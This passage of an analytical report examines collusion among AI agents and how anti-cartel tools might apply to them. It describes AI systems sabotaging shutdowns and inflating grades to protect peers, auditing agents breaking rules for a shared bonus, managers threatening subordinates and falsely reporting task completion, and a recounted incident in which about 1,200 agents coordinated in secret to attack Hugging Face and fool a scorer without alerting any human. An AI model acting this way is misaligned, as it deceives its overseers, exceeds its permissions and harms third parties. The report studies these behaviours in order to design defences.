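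The models may also have realised that they were in a test, which could have affected the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being examined, or misbehave because nothing real is at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recordings of agents' work on other tasks into shutdown tests, also raises the concern that published tests can enter the training data of later models. Potter's team repeated the copying tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 in the software that people use to run these models as coding agents, and again found peer-preservation. In 16 runs the agents inspected the supposed weights and found that the file was almost entirely zeros, and in two of those they also found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

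Test awareness therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it makes it hard to predict how large the effect would be in real audits. Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't settle the matter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 helped one another without permission, but joining an attack is rather different from refusing to fail another AI system in an audit.

Duke University (2026) reports that the researchers warned against inferring sentience or "friendship", and it gives two likelier causes. One is that developers train models to avoid causing harm, and the models extend this to the "harm" of deleting a working AI. Agents treated humans and AI systems equally, refused on ethical grounds, and sabotaged shutdowns more often when these seemed more final, all of which supports this explanation. If it is right, an AI auditor will be honest about small faults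 and lenient about those with the worst consequences, when the company needs the reverse. But concern about harm doesn't explain why agents protected uncooperative peers less, since deletion harms them just as much.

The other cause is imitation of people. Human writing is full of workers who return favours and cover for colleagues. A model that learned this habit would protect cooperative humans and AIs alike, and uncooperative ones less. Imitation fits the results better than concern about harm alone, though both could be at work. If imitation is a cause, auditors should be most lenient towards agents they have worked with for a long time. The Stuttgart and Oxford agents also fit this explanation, because they sabotaged shutdown less often when the agent being shut down was unfamiliar.

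AI models can also treat one another harshly. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested models as managers of another AI that refused to do its task. Anthropic's models made no threats, but every model from another developer threatened the subordinate. Gemini and Grok also falsely reported that the task was complete. Gemini models had protected their peers in Potter's experiments, so a model's assigned role may affect its behaviour more than any general attitude to other AI systems. An inspector with no ties to the agents it inspects might be stricter than a teammate, but the false reports show that a harsh manager can still mislead its owner.

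### Grades that have consequences

The company could try to hide from the auditor what its grades are for. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether other models' answers are safe, and told some of them that their verdicts would have consequences. The judges became more lenient or didn't change in 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, consequence, question set and answer type. They tended to be more lenient whether the consequence was retraining, decommissioning or deployment, although the researchers had predicted that the prospect of deployment would make them stricter.

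A grader can score 20 answers without being told that there is a pass mark. A short conventional program, with no past interactions with other systems, could then compare the score with the threshold and start the shutdown. This follows Drexler's principle of giving each system only the information its task requires. This separation works less well when the auditor has to make a recommendation or can guess the audit's purpose from the documents it is given.

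If the auditor must know the consequence of failing an agent, the company could make that consequence less severe. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that in some tests Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Those tests concerned a model's own replacement, but an auditor might also be more willing to fail an agent if the auditor knew the company would archive the agent's weights instead of deleting them.

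Auditing would not help if auditors passed bad work for a reward. In an experiment described in Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, Xinrui Shi and Diyi Yang of Stanford University and Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech had pairs of agents check each other's work on ten tasks in a row. The two agents shared a bonus for every correct verdict, but the rules let them approve work only after reading its complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so honest agents had to reject everything and lose the bonus. In 66% of rounds, both agents approved the work without having seen the complete log.

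Models reached this result in different ways. Gemini-3.7-Flash usually negotiated openly, while GPT-5.6-Luna tended to break the rule after its partner had done so and collected the bonus. Both Claude Opus 4.6 agents usually decided to ignore the rule without discussing it. The agents' verdicts were usually right, because they had done 85–94% of the tasks correctly. But a company requires evidence to catch the remaining 6–15%, and blind approval lets all of those through. The remedy is to fix the incentive, by allowing longer messages or paying for justified rejections, and is unrelated to shutdown.

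An owner who doesn't know which problem it has can plant some agents that ought to fail among those it sends for audit. An auditor that passes such agents 45% of the time has a 99.7% chance of passing at least one of ten, if its decisions are independent. One that passes them 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing none, and so escaping detection. The planted agents also have to look real, since an auditor that recognised them could grade them honestly and go on protecting the others. Records of agents the owner has already retired for poor work would probably be more convincing than anything it could invent.

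## The July 2026 incident in which separate agents joined forces

In the shutdown experiments, researchers wrote the history of cooperation that made one agent lenient towards another. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents built up such a history themselves. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

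*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, is the fullest account of how the agents came to act together. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them read the agents' records on its premises, but it set the scope and could redact non-public information. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched the others as helpers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she was wrong, because completely separate agents had acted together without a common planner.

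### How the message board grew

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which could run for days. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

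On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

An earlier board had begun in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file and more notes followed. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were communicating again within a day. OpenAI points out that the model mainly responsible had been trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing the messages did not remove the model's tendency to communicate this way, so an owner who resets its agents to prevent collusion may get less protection than it expects.

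OpenAI thinks the habit began with legitimate training, in which models learn to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a way to communicate, and training reinforced this. More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, then became much more common during one of the model's training runs. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* had predicted this kind of spillover.

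### Why they wanted to see the scorer

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, which might show how the scoring worked.

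Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. The model could assign an agent several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
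| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, although the investigators had no time to check the labels closely.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI without improving their own results.

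The agents had little reason to compete. OpenAI scored each one separately, so one agent's success took nothing from another, and a trick that fooled the scorer would help them all. If OpenAI had instead passed only the best 120 of the 1,200 agents, an agent that found a working trick could have guaranteed its own pass by keeping the trick secret. Sharing it with everyone would have cut that agent's chance to one in ten. The incident doesn't show whether the agents would still have shared under those conditions.

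### How they divided the work

The agent that started the board later heard from another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it its notes. This successor became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

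Agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent might claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case an owner went silent, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. But agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

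After one agent accidentally posted in another's name on July 13, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Brin wants AI systems to have verifiable identities so that others can hold them to account. These agents used such identities to make one another's instructions more trustworthy, which suggests that reliable identities can also help conspirators.

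### Helping at a cost

Through the board, agents shared tools and discoveries and ran experiments that no agent could have run alone. By July 13, though, they still hadn't found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined.

Agents often got nothing in return for their help. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another in return for the same favour, but most agents shared freely. The investigators noticed no free-riding, such as an agent persuading others to do the general work while it concentrated on its own task, though agents did prefer work that would also help them.

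Some agents took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In theory, these agents should have been the hardest to persuade, because they were close to their last round.

The sacrifice was often small. Many agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag. Suppose such an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain three expected passes and lose 0.02. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Another tried to delay its experiment by two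 hours, but apparently gave in, citing fairness, after a recruiter told it to honour its commitment.

The agent that had proposed a series of experiments on the scorer put its own task ahead of the group. It prepared its experiment, estimated that the experiment carried more than a 10% risk of making it fail the task, and deleted it minutes before submitting.

### Agents that objected or stayed out

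About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Most had probably stopped running before the attack or found the board after the attack had faded. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined.

Many of the agents that joined the attack recognised that it was wrong. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

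Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and took no part. OpenAI quotes two that "walked away", without saying how many others did. It also says that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. This would be the closest the incident came to AI systems policing one another, but OpenAI doesn't describe the actions in its post or say whether they worked.

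Objections to particular tactics sometimes succeeded. Two agents were working from a system that the group had hacked when one asked the board to approve or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. The other vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed.

No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the records found between three and six that had considered it. Some of these decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether one existed. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

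This result is discouraging for anyone relying on a single defector to expose a plot. If 1,200 agents had each decided independently and none had reported, we could be 95% confident that the chance of a given agent reporting was below about 1 in 400. A coalition of fifty such agents would keep its secret at least 88% of the time. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so they made far fewer than 1,200 independent decisions. Nor had anyone offered them the reward for reporting that Brin proposes.

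### A participant as investigator

The investigators had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and only six days on site. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

They checked its work by hand where they could and caught no lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed any. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol's first search for deception also missed that agents had falsified parts of their own records. A later search found that at least 96 agents had done so, though all the cases it found were small and obvious tests.

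Sol may simply have been careless. However, models in the peer-preservation experiments also gave other AI systems better grades than they deserved, so the investigators' more reassuring findings need particular caution, such as the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. A model from another developer could have rechecked a sample of the records. OpenAI might not want to send them to a competitor, but it could run an openly available model on its own computers.

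The main figures are better supported. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages and found the likely author of 99 of them in their records. Their earlier drafts relied on about 285 records, which turned out to cover only a minority of the attack.

### What one incident can show

The agents met nearly all of Drexler's conditions for collusion. Most were copies of one model, they had similar tasks and a common goal, and they could all read the same board for days. The exception was their large number, which by his list should make collusion harder, but that is true only when a plan needs every agent to take part. This plan could proceed without the few agents that refused, as long as they kept quiet.

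The group depended more heavily on its coordinators. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, probably because they were shut down from outside. They included all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, though this may also have been because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A new set of agents then found the board and adopted the signing method that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI reports that agents later broke into its own systems, and that it began to stop the tests only on July 19.

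The incident is much weaker evidence about rivals. No agent stood to gain by exposing another, and all of them came from one company. GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated with the other model, so agents didn't have to be exact copies to cooperate, but OpenAI had trained both. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. That suggests the habit isn't peculiar to OpenAI's agents, but it doesn't suggest that agents from competing companies would use the same board to help one another.

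The incident also shows little about how often such groups would form in ordinary use. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, and those that did were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards. In a test it designed afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

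OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop safely when a task is broken. Either kind of training might have kept many agents out of the attack. But an agent that only withdraws leaves the others free to continue, as happened when a few agents refused in July.

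## Anti-cartel law and its tools applied to AI agents

OpenAI's agents planned their attack on a message board that investigators could read afterwards. Human price-fixers usually leave less evidence, and governments have spent more than a century learning to catch them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may do together, and its enforcers have ways to turn conspirators against one another. But lawmakers wrote it for people and firms, and AI agents can do several things that neither can.

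### Agreements and parallel prices

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade, including agreements to fix prices. Section 2 bans firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors.

Two petrol station owners who meet and fix a price break the law, but they usually don't if each just watches the other's sign and matches it, even though drivers may pay the same. A court can infer a secret agreement from other evidence, but not from parallel prices alone. This is partly because a seller can hardly ignore its rivals' prices, and a judge who ordered it to do so would have to work out what it should charge instead.

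Tacit collusion, the kind that pricing agents learn, is mostly legal. *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (Crane, 2024) uses four cases from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke to show the limits of the law.

| What the firms do | Does the ban on agreements apply? |
|---|---|
| Agree with one another to use a particular pricing algorithm | Probably |
| Separately hand their pricing to the same algorithm | Probably |
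| Build their own algorithms, each knowing that parallel high prices will probably follow | Only if courts stretch current law considerably |
| Leave pricing to systems that watch the whole market and decide for themselves | Perhaps not, because no person ever sets a price |

The GPT-4 sellers in the pricing experiments come closest to the last row, since their owners told them only to pursue profit and they raised prices without exchanging messages. Crane cites estimates that authorities detect fewer than 20% of even ordinary cartels.

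### The RealPage case

The best-known American case concerns a shared algorithm, sold by the Texas company RealPage, that recommends rents to landlords. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the recommendations drew on confidential data from competing landlords, such as the rents their tenants actually paid. The federal government and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

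In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and any confidential data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying the market for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

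A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), and the Justice Department (2026) referred to the judgment as entered in a July filing. Four of the six property managers have also settled. In October, another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who had brought their own claims (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

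In the continuing litigation, RealPage argues that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, and the states have asked the court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* notes that the settlement didn't require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. Since a settlement isn't a ruling, other companies can't be sure how a court would have decided the case.

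Old data makes collusion harder because a landlord can't punish a price cut it hasn't seen. In the earlier pricing example, two sellers could sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of 0.5 if punishment followed in the next round. Suppose each round is a month and each landlord sees the other's rents only a year later. A landlord that undercuts then keeps its extra profit for 12 months, and the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises to the twelfth root of 0.5, or about 0.94 a month. That still requires little patience, since a landlord need only value a dollar next year at 50 cents today. Delay alone therefore wouldn't stop landlords from colluding, and they can still see one another's advertised rents.

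Some states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. New York's 2025 law on residential rents targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. Neither law is much use against two separate AI agents that learn to keep prices high by watching each other's public prices.

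### Would regulation have to replace competition?

Crane thinks this gap will widen until antitrust law stops working. Firms will tell AI systems to maximise long-run profit, which is legal, and the systems will arrive at high prices on their own. A court won't be able to follow the systems' reasoning, so it will have nothing to condemn except the instruction.

He expects the ban on exclusion to fail for the same reason. In his example, an ice-cream machine beside a beach adjusts its prices to earn as much as possible but never sells below cost. It learns to cut prices sharply whenever another vendor appears, and so others stop coming. The machine has driven out its competitors without planning to, and without the below-cost pricing that courts look for.

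Crane also expects AI to concentrate the economy in a few enormous firms, because AI systems improve with use and a system that masters one task can often learn others. Economists made similar predictions about large industrial firms in the 1890s, and courts rejected them. Crane replies that the government could break up Standard Oil and AT&T with little loss because the advantages of size had stopped growing, whereas with AI they may keep growing for much longer. He admits that they could level off with AI too.

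The law could require a dominant firm to run separate AI systems that compete as if each were an independent business. Crane doubts this would work, because systems that can collude across companies can also collude within one, and the owner would still hold all the power. He thinks governments will instead regulate the goals of AI systems. A regulator might require a firm's AI to maximise the total benefit to everyone affected, then divide the gains among the firm, its workers and its customers by a formula.

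This proposal depends on Crane's claim that an AI's aims are easy to read because somebody has to program them. That is true of the Q-learning sellers, because anyone can inspect their rule for updating scores. It is much less true of LLMs, whose instructions are readable but not always followed. In the shutdown experiments, models disobeyed clear instructions in order to protect other models. A regulator could therefore approve an AI's aims without knowing whether the AI had adopted them. Crane adds that regulators will need AI tools as capable as the firms' own, so people would again depend on one AI to check another.

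Others expect competition law to adapt. Crane discusses Jonathan Baker's proposal that courts should presume an agreement when firms compete in several markets, set prices by algorithm, and could deter undercutting by quickly matching price cuts. The presumption would apply only if new entrants wouldn't disrupt the arrangement. Firms could rebut it by showing that their prices respond to costs and demand as they would if the firms competed only once. Crane thinks AI's opacity would soon make this test obsolete.

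But Baker's test concerns what an algorithm does, which an outsider can observe without understanding how the algorithm reasons. An investigator could put a copy of a firm's pricing agent in a simulated market, cut a rival's price to see how the agent responds, and repeat this a thousand times. Keppo and colleagues similarly argue that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produces them, and that authorities already target conduct when they deal with human collusion. They also suggest that merger reviewers consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike.

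Such a test would catch agents that retaliate, but could miss those that habitually charge high prices without retaliating. Lee's Gemini sellers rarely responded to price cuts, yet their customers paid too much. If the law prohibited high prices regardless of their cause, courts would have to decide what the right prices were, which would be close to the regulation Crane predicts.

Crane expects antitrust law to last a generation or more, because firms adopt new technology slowly and laws often outlive their original reasons. Merger control should last longest, because two companies that want to combine have to notify the authorities, who can refuse. But merger control applies to companies, so if two firms' AI systems adopted a joint policy without a change in ownership, there might be no deal to notify.

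### Sanctions

Companies and online platforms can copy the methods that authorities use against human cartels without waiting for new laws. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these methods into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. It proposes a version of each for AI agents but doesn't test them.

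Sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. An Australian court fined two waste companies for fixing prices and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. The World Bank bars firms that collude on its projects from winning more of its contracts.

A platform could lower an AI agent's score for colluding and for the steps that led up to it. It could also switch off the agent's communication channels, shared memory or tools, restrict the agent to low-value deals, suspend it or ban it. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, Q-learning programs paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. A real authority would need a fairer trigger, because a seller with a better product may have good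 reason to charge more than average.

*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for deterrence. If collusion earns an agent Δπ more per round than competing, *p* is the chance that the authority catches it, and *S* is what it then loses, the penalty is sufficient if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

Suppose collusion earns an agent an extra 2.25 and the authority catches one case in four. To deter collusion, the penalty has to be at least 9. It might be a fine of 3 plus 6 in lost business, because customers avoid an agent with a bad record. If the agent can return under a new name, it loses only the 3, and the authority would have to catch three cases in four to deter it.

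Human firms sometimes change their names, but an AI developer can give a model a new identity more easily. Idowu and colleagues point out that if a platform bans Model A, the model's developer might offer Model A.1, with 1% of the parameters changed. Registered identities would help only if somebody decided how much a model must change before it counts as a different one.

It is also unclear whom to punish. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to decisions by particular people, but the cause of an agent's collusion may lie anywhere in its training. Fining the agent's owner avoids this problem and gives the owner a reason to choose agents carefully. But a fine may be unfair to an owner who couldn't have foreseen the collusion, and heavy fines could lead owners to forbid harmless cooperation too.

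### Leniency and informers

A cartel's members know far more about it than any investigator does. Many governments therefore offer immunity to the first member that confesses, and reduced penalties to those that confess later. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel with other truck makers. Some countries also pay informers a share of the fines.

A platform could offer the same deal to the first agent that breaks with a coalition and hands over its records. Idowu and colleagues also suggest using agents that serve only as informants. Some would watch messages and prices without competing, and others would disturb a market to see whether suspicious coordination survived.

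The theory of repeated games shows how large an informer's reward must be. In the earlier pricing example, each seller made 2.25 more per round by colluding than by competing. If one of them reports the arrangement, and both then compete forever, the informer gives up

2.25 + 2.25δ + 2.25δ² + … = 2.25/(1 − δ).

With a discount factor δ of 0.8, this comes to 11.25, so the seller gains by reporting only if the bounty is larger than that. With δ at 0.95, the bounty has to exceed 45, so it is expensive to get patient colluders to report.

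A smaller bounty is enough if the informer can cheat its partner before reporting. If it undercuts its partner for one round and reports at the end of that round, it makes an extra 2.25, and its later losses are worth 9, so any bounty above 6.75 is enough.

Suspicion lowers the price further. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 10% chance each round that its partner will report first, in which case the seller will have to pay a fine of 10. Compared with competing, staying silent is then worth

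(0.9 × 2.25 − 0.1 × 10)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 3.7,

and a bounty of 4 would persuade it to report. If it thinks the chance is above about 18%, it does better to report even without a bounty. The partner can reason in the same way, which makes each of them more likely to report. This is how leniency starts a race to confess.

Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) for breaking up collusion among pricing programs. A regulator promises to top up the revenue of the first program to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. This gives each program a reason to cut first. In theory, they all return to competitive prices at once and the regulator never has to pay.

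Leniency is harder to apply to AI agents. A human informer can hand over emails that a court can check, while an agent might offer only its own summary of what happened. Two Q-learning programs that drifted into high prices may have nothing to confess, because neither contains any representation of an agreement. LLM agents can recognise wrongdoing, and many did during the attack on Hugging Face, but none of those reported it.

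Agents could also exploit the bounty. Suppose two sellers collude, one reports it for a bounty of 12, and they start again a round later under new names. They lose one round of collusion, worth 4.5 to the pair, and gain 12. They could take turns reporting and make more from bounties than from high prices. The regulator could prevent this by fining the other seller at least as much as it pays the informer, but only if the other seller couldn't avoid the fine by changing its name.

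The shop's owner is another obstacle, because it profits from collusion between pricing agents and so has little reason to install an agent that might report it. A company with two colluding auditors, by contrast, loses from the collusion and would gladly pay to find out about it.

### What an AI system would count as a reward

The bounty calculation assumes that the agent responds to the bounty. A Q-learning seller does, because the rule that updates its scores includes profit, and adding 12 to that profit makes the seller more likely to repeat the action that earned the bounty.

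An LLM agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so a bounty can influence it only through the text it reads. The agent will respond to the bounty if its instructions tell it to earn money, or if training has made it inclined to pursue whatever counts as success in its task. Experiments suggest that stated rewards influence LLM agents. In one experiment, pairs of auditing agents broke a rule in most rounds to earn a shared bonus.

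An agent's patience, measured by its discount factor, can be set in its prompt, as it was in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. An owner could therefore reduce the bounty needed to get an agent to inform by lowering its discount factor. At a discount factor of 0, the necessary bounty falls from 11.25 to 2.25.

Developers could also train agents to report collusion by giving them higher scores when they expose it in simulated cases. This would make reporting more likely even if the agent didn't want anything. But the agent might learn to report only the kinds of collusion that appeared in the simulations.

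Penalties are harder to design. An AI can't go to prison, and a suspension mainly hurts its owner. The threat of deletion might discourage agents from reporting their partners, since many models in the shutdown experiments falsified grades to save another model from deletion. A platform might get more reports if it moved the guilty agent to other work instead.

### Monitoring and auditing

Authorities use confessions to find cartels, but they also screen bids for signs of collusion. Electricity regulators look for suspicious patterns, such as generators holding back capacity at the same time, and procurement authorities use programs trained on past cartel cases to spot rigged tenders. Investigators use the results to decide where to look more closely.

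AI agents are in some respects easier to monitor than people. A platform can log the agents' messages, prices, use of tools and changes to memory. Auditors can replay an episode with the messages removed, which no investigator can do with a meeting of executives. If prices stay just as high, the messages probably weren't sustaining them. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some agents at random, so that an agent can't avoid detection by behaving well only when it expects an audit.

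A good screen for collusion can flag mostly innocent agents if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs of agents collude, and a screen catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 guilty pairs and 495 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs are guilty. Suspending every flagged pair would do a lot of damage, so the platform has to investigate first.

Investigators have to distinguish coordination from correlation, because two copies of one model with the same data may charge the same price without reacting to each other. An auditor could test for a reaction by changing one copy's price in a replay and seeing whether the other responds. In a new kind of market, a harder problem is deciding what competitive behaviour should look like, because there are no past examples to compare against.

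Agents may also learn what the screen looks for. They could add random changes to their prices, or take turns being the cheapest. If the monitor is an AI, it could be lenient towards the agents it watches or collude with them.

### Market design

It may be better to design markets so that collusion is difficult in the first place. For example, a sealed-bid auction lets a cartel member secretly bid less than it promised and win the contract, whereas bidders in an open auction see one another's bids and can immediately punish anyone who breaks a deal.

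Authorities can also limit what competitors tell one another, or let new competitors into the market. The European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing price rises that they weren't bound to make, because the announcements let them signal their plans to one another. In France, three mobile operators had avoided offering low-cost brands that would take customers from their main ones. After a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands.

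For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest sealing choices, restricting messages, delaying data or sharing only part of it, and regularly adding new agents. Most of these measures also follow from Drexler's conditions against collusion. Agents could deal with one another under changing pseudonyms to prevent lasting partnerships. To still allow sanctions, which need lasting identities, a platform could keep each agent's registered name to itself and show the other agents a new pseudonym each time.

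Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, citing Keppo and colleagues, whose study didn't compare developers. *Institutional AI* did. When no rules restrained them, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, and identical pairs averaged 3.0.

Agents blocked from one channel may communicate through another, such as the timing or order of their actions. The measures can also interfere with one another. For instance, a platform that stops agents from sending messages freely may also remove an informer's way of reporting, so it would need to give each agent a private line to the authorities.

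### Governance

Governance covers the procedures around a market. On some construction projects, independent observers sit in on the evaluation of bids. Bidders may have to sign a certificate that they haven't consulted their competitors, which makes it easier to prosecute those who lie. Many agencies rotate their staff, because an inspector who deals with the same firms for years may start to share their views.

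Idowu and colleagues suggest that AI developers document how they trained and instructed each agent, and that the team responsible for an agent's performance have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also suggest that companies test groups of agents in simulations and small pilots before relying on them, and that people keep the power to shut the agents down.

A certificate works among humans because a person who signs a false one can be prosecuted. An AI agent could produce the same statement but could not be prosecuted for perjury, so its owner would have to sign instead, and the owner might not know whether the statement was true.

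Rotating auditors may also be less effective with AI agents than in a human agency. A company that replaced an auditor with a fresh copy of the same model would break up a partnership based on memory, but the model's inclinations would stay the same, as they did when OpenAI's agents lost their first message board. To change those inclinations, the company would have to use a different model.

Scale and speed are further obstacles. Thousands of agents may interact millions of times a day, too often for people to review each interaction. They may also change their strategies within hours, while regulations take years. If something goes wrong, the model's developer, the company that adapted the model and the platform that hosted it can each blame the others.

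### An experiment with published rules

*Institutional AI* contains the most direct test of such institutions. It reused the game from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, in which two firms can collude by each concentrating on one of two goods. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in identical and mixed pairs, with 90 markets under each of three sets of rules.

Under one set, nothing restrained the agents. Under another, their prompts banned collusion. Under the third, the researchers published a full list of offences and penalties, and a conventional program checked each round's output for signs of collusion. An offending firm received a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could earn credits towards a lower fine by returning to competitive behaviour. A permanent log recorded each decision.

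| | No rules | Written ban only | Published rules and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban had little overall effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average score was higher with the ban (3.6) than without it (2.9), though that average comes from only 15 runs, so the rise could be due to chance. The same model obeyed such a ban in Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, so a written ban that works in one market may fail in another.

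Because the detector was a conventional program, the agents couldn't persuade it to ignore offences. But its threats alone weren't enough to prevent them, and only nine of the 90 runs passed without any action. Over all the runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't offended for long enough. Most of the agents seem to have learned from being fined, which means they offended first. That would do serious harm if the offence were an attack on a power grid.

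The collusion score can also miss collusion. It measures how far the firms divided the two goods between them, which is much the same thing the detector checked for. Two firms could each make half of both goods while keeping total output as low as a monopolist would. Their customers would pay monopoly prices, but the firms would score 0. The detector might have caught this, because it also checked for firms whose output stayed too similar.

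Total profit was 16% lower with penalties than with no rules, which suggests that customers may have gained. But part of the drop came from fines, so the 16% figure doesn't show how much they gained. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and it leaves tests of larger markets and of agents that can talk to one another for later work.

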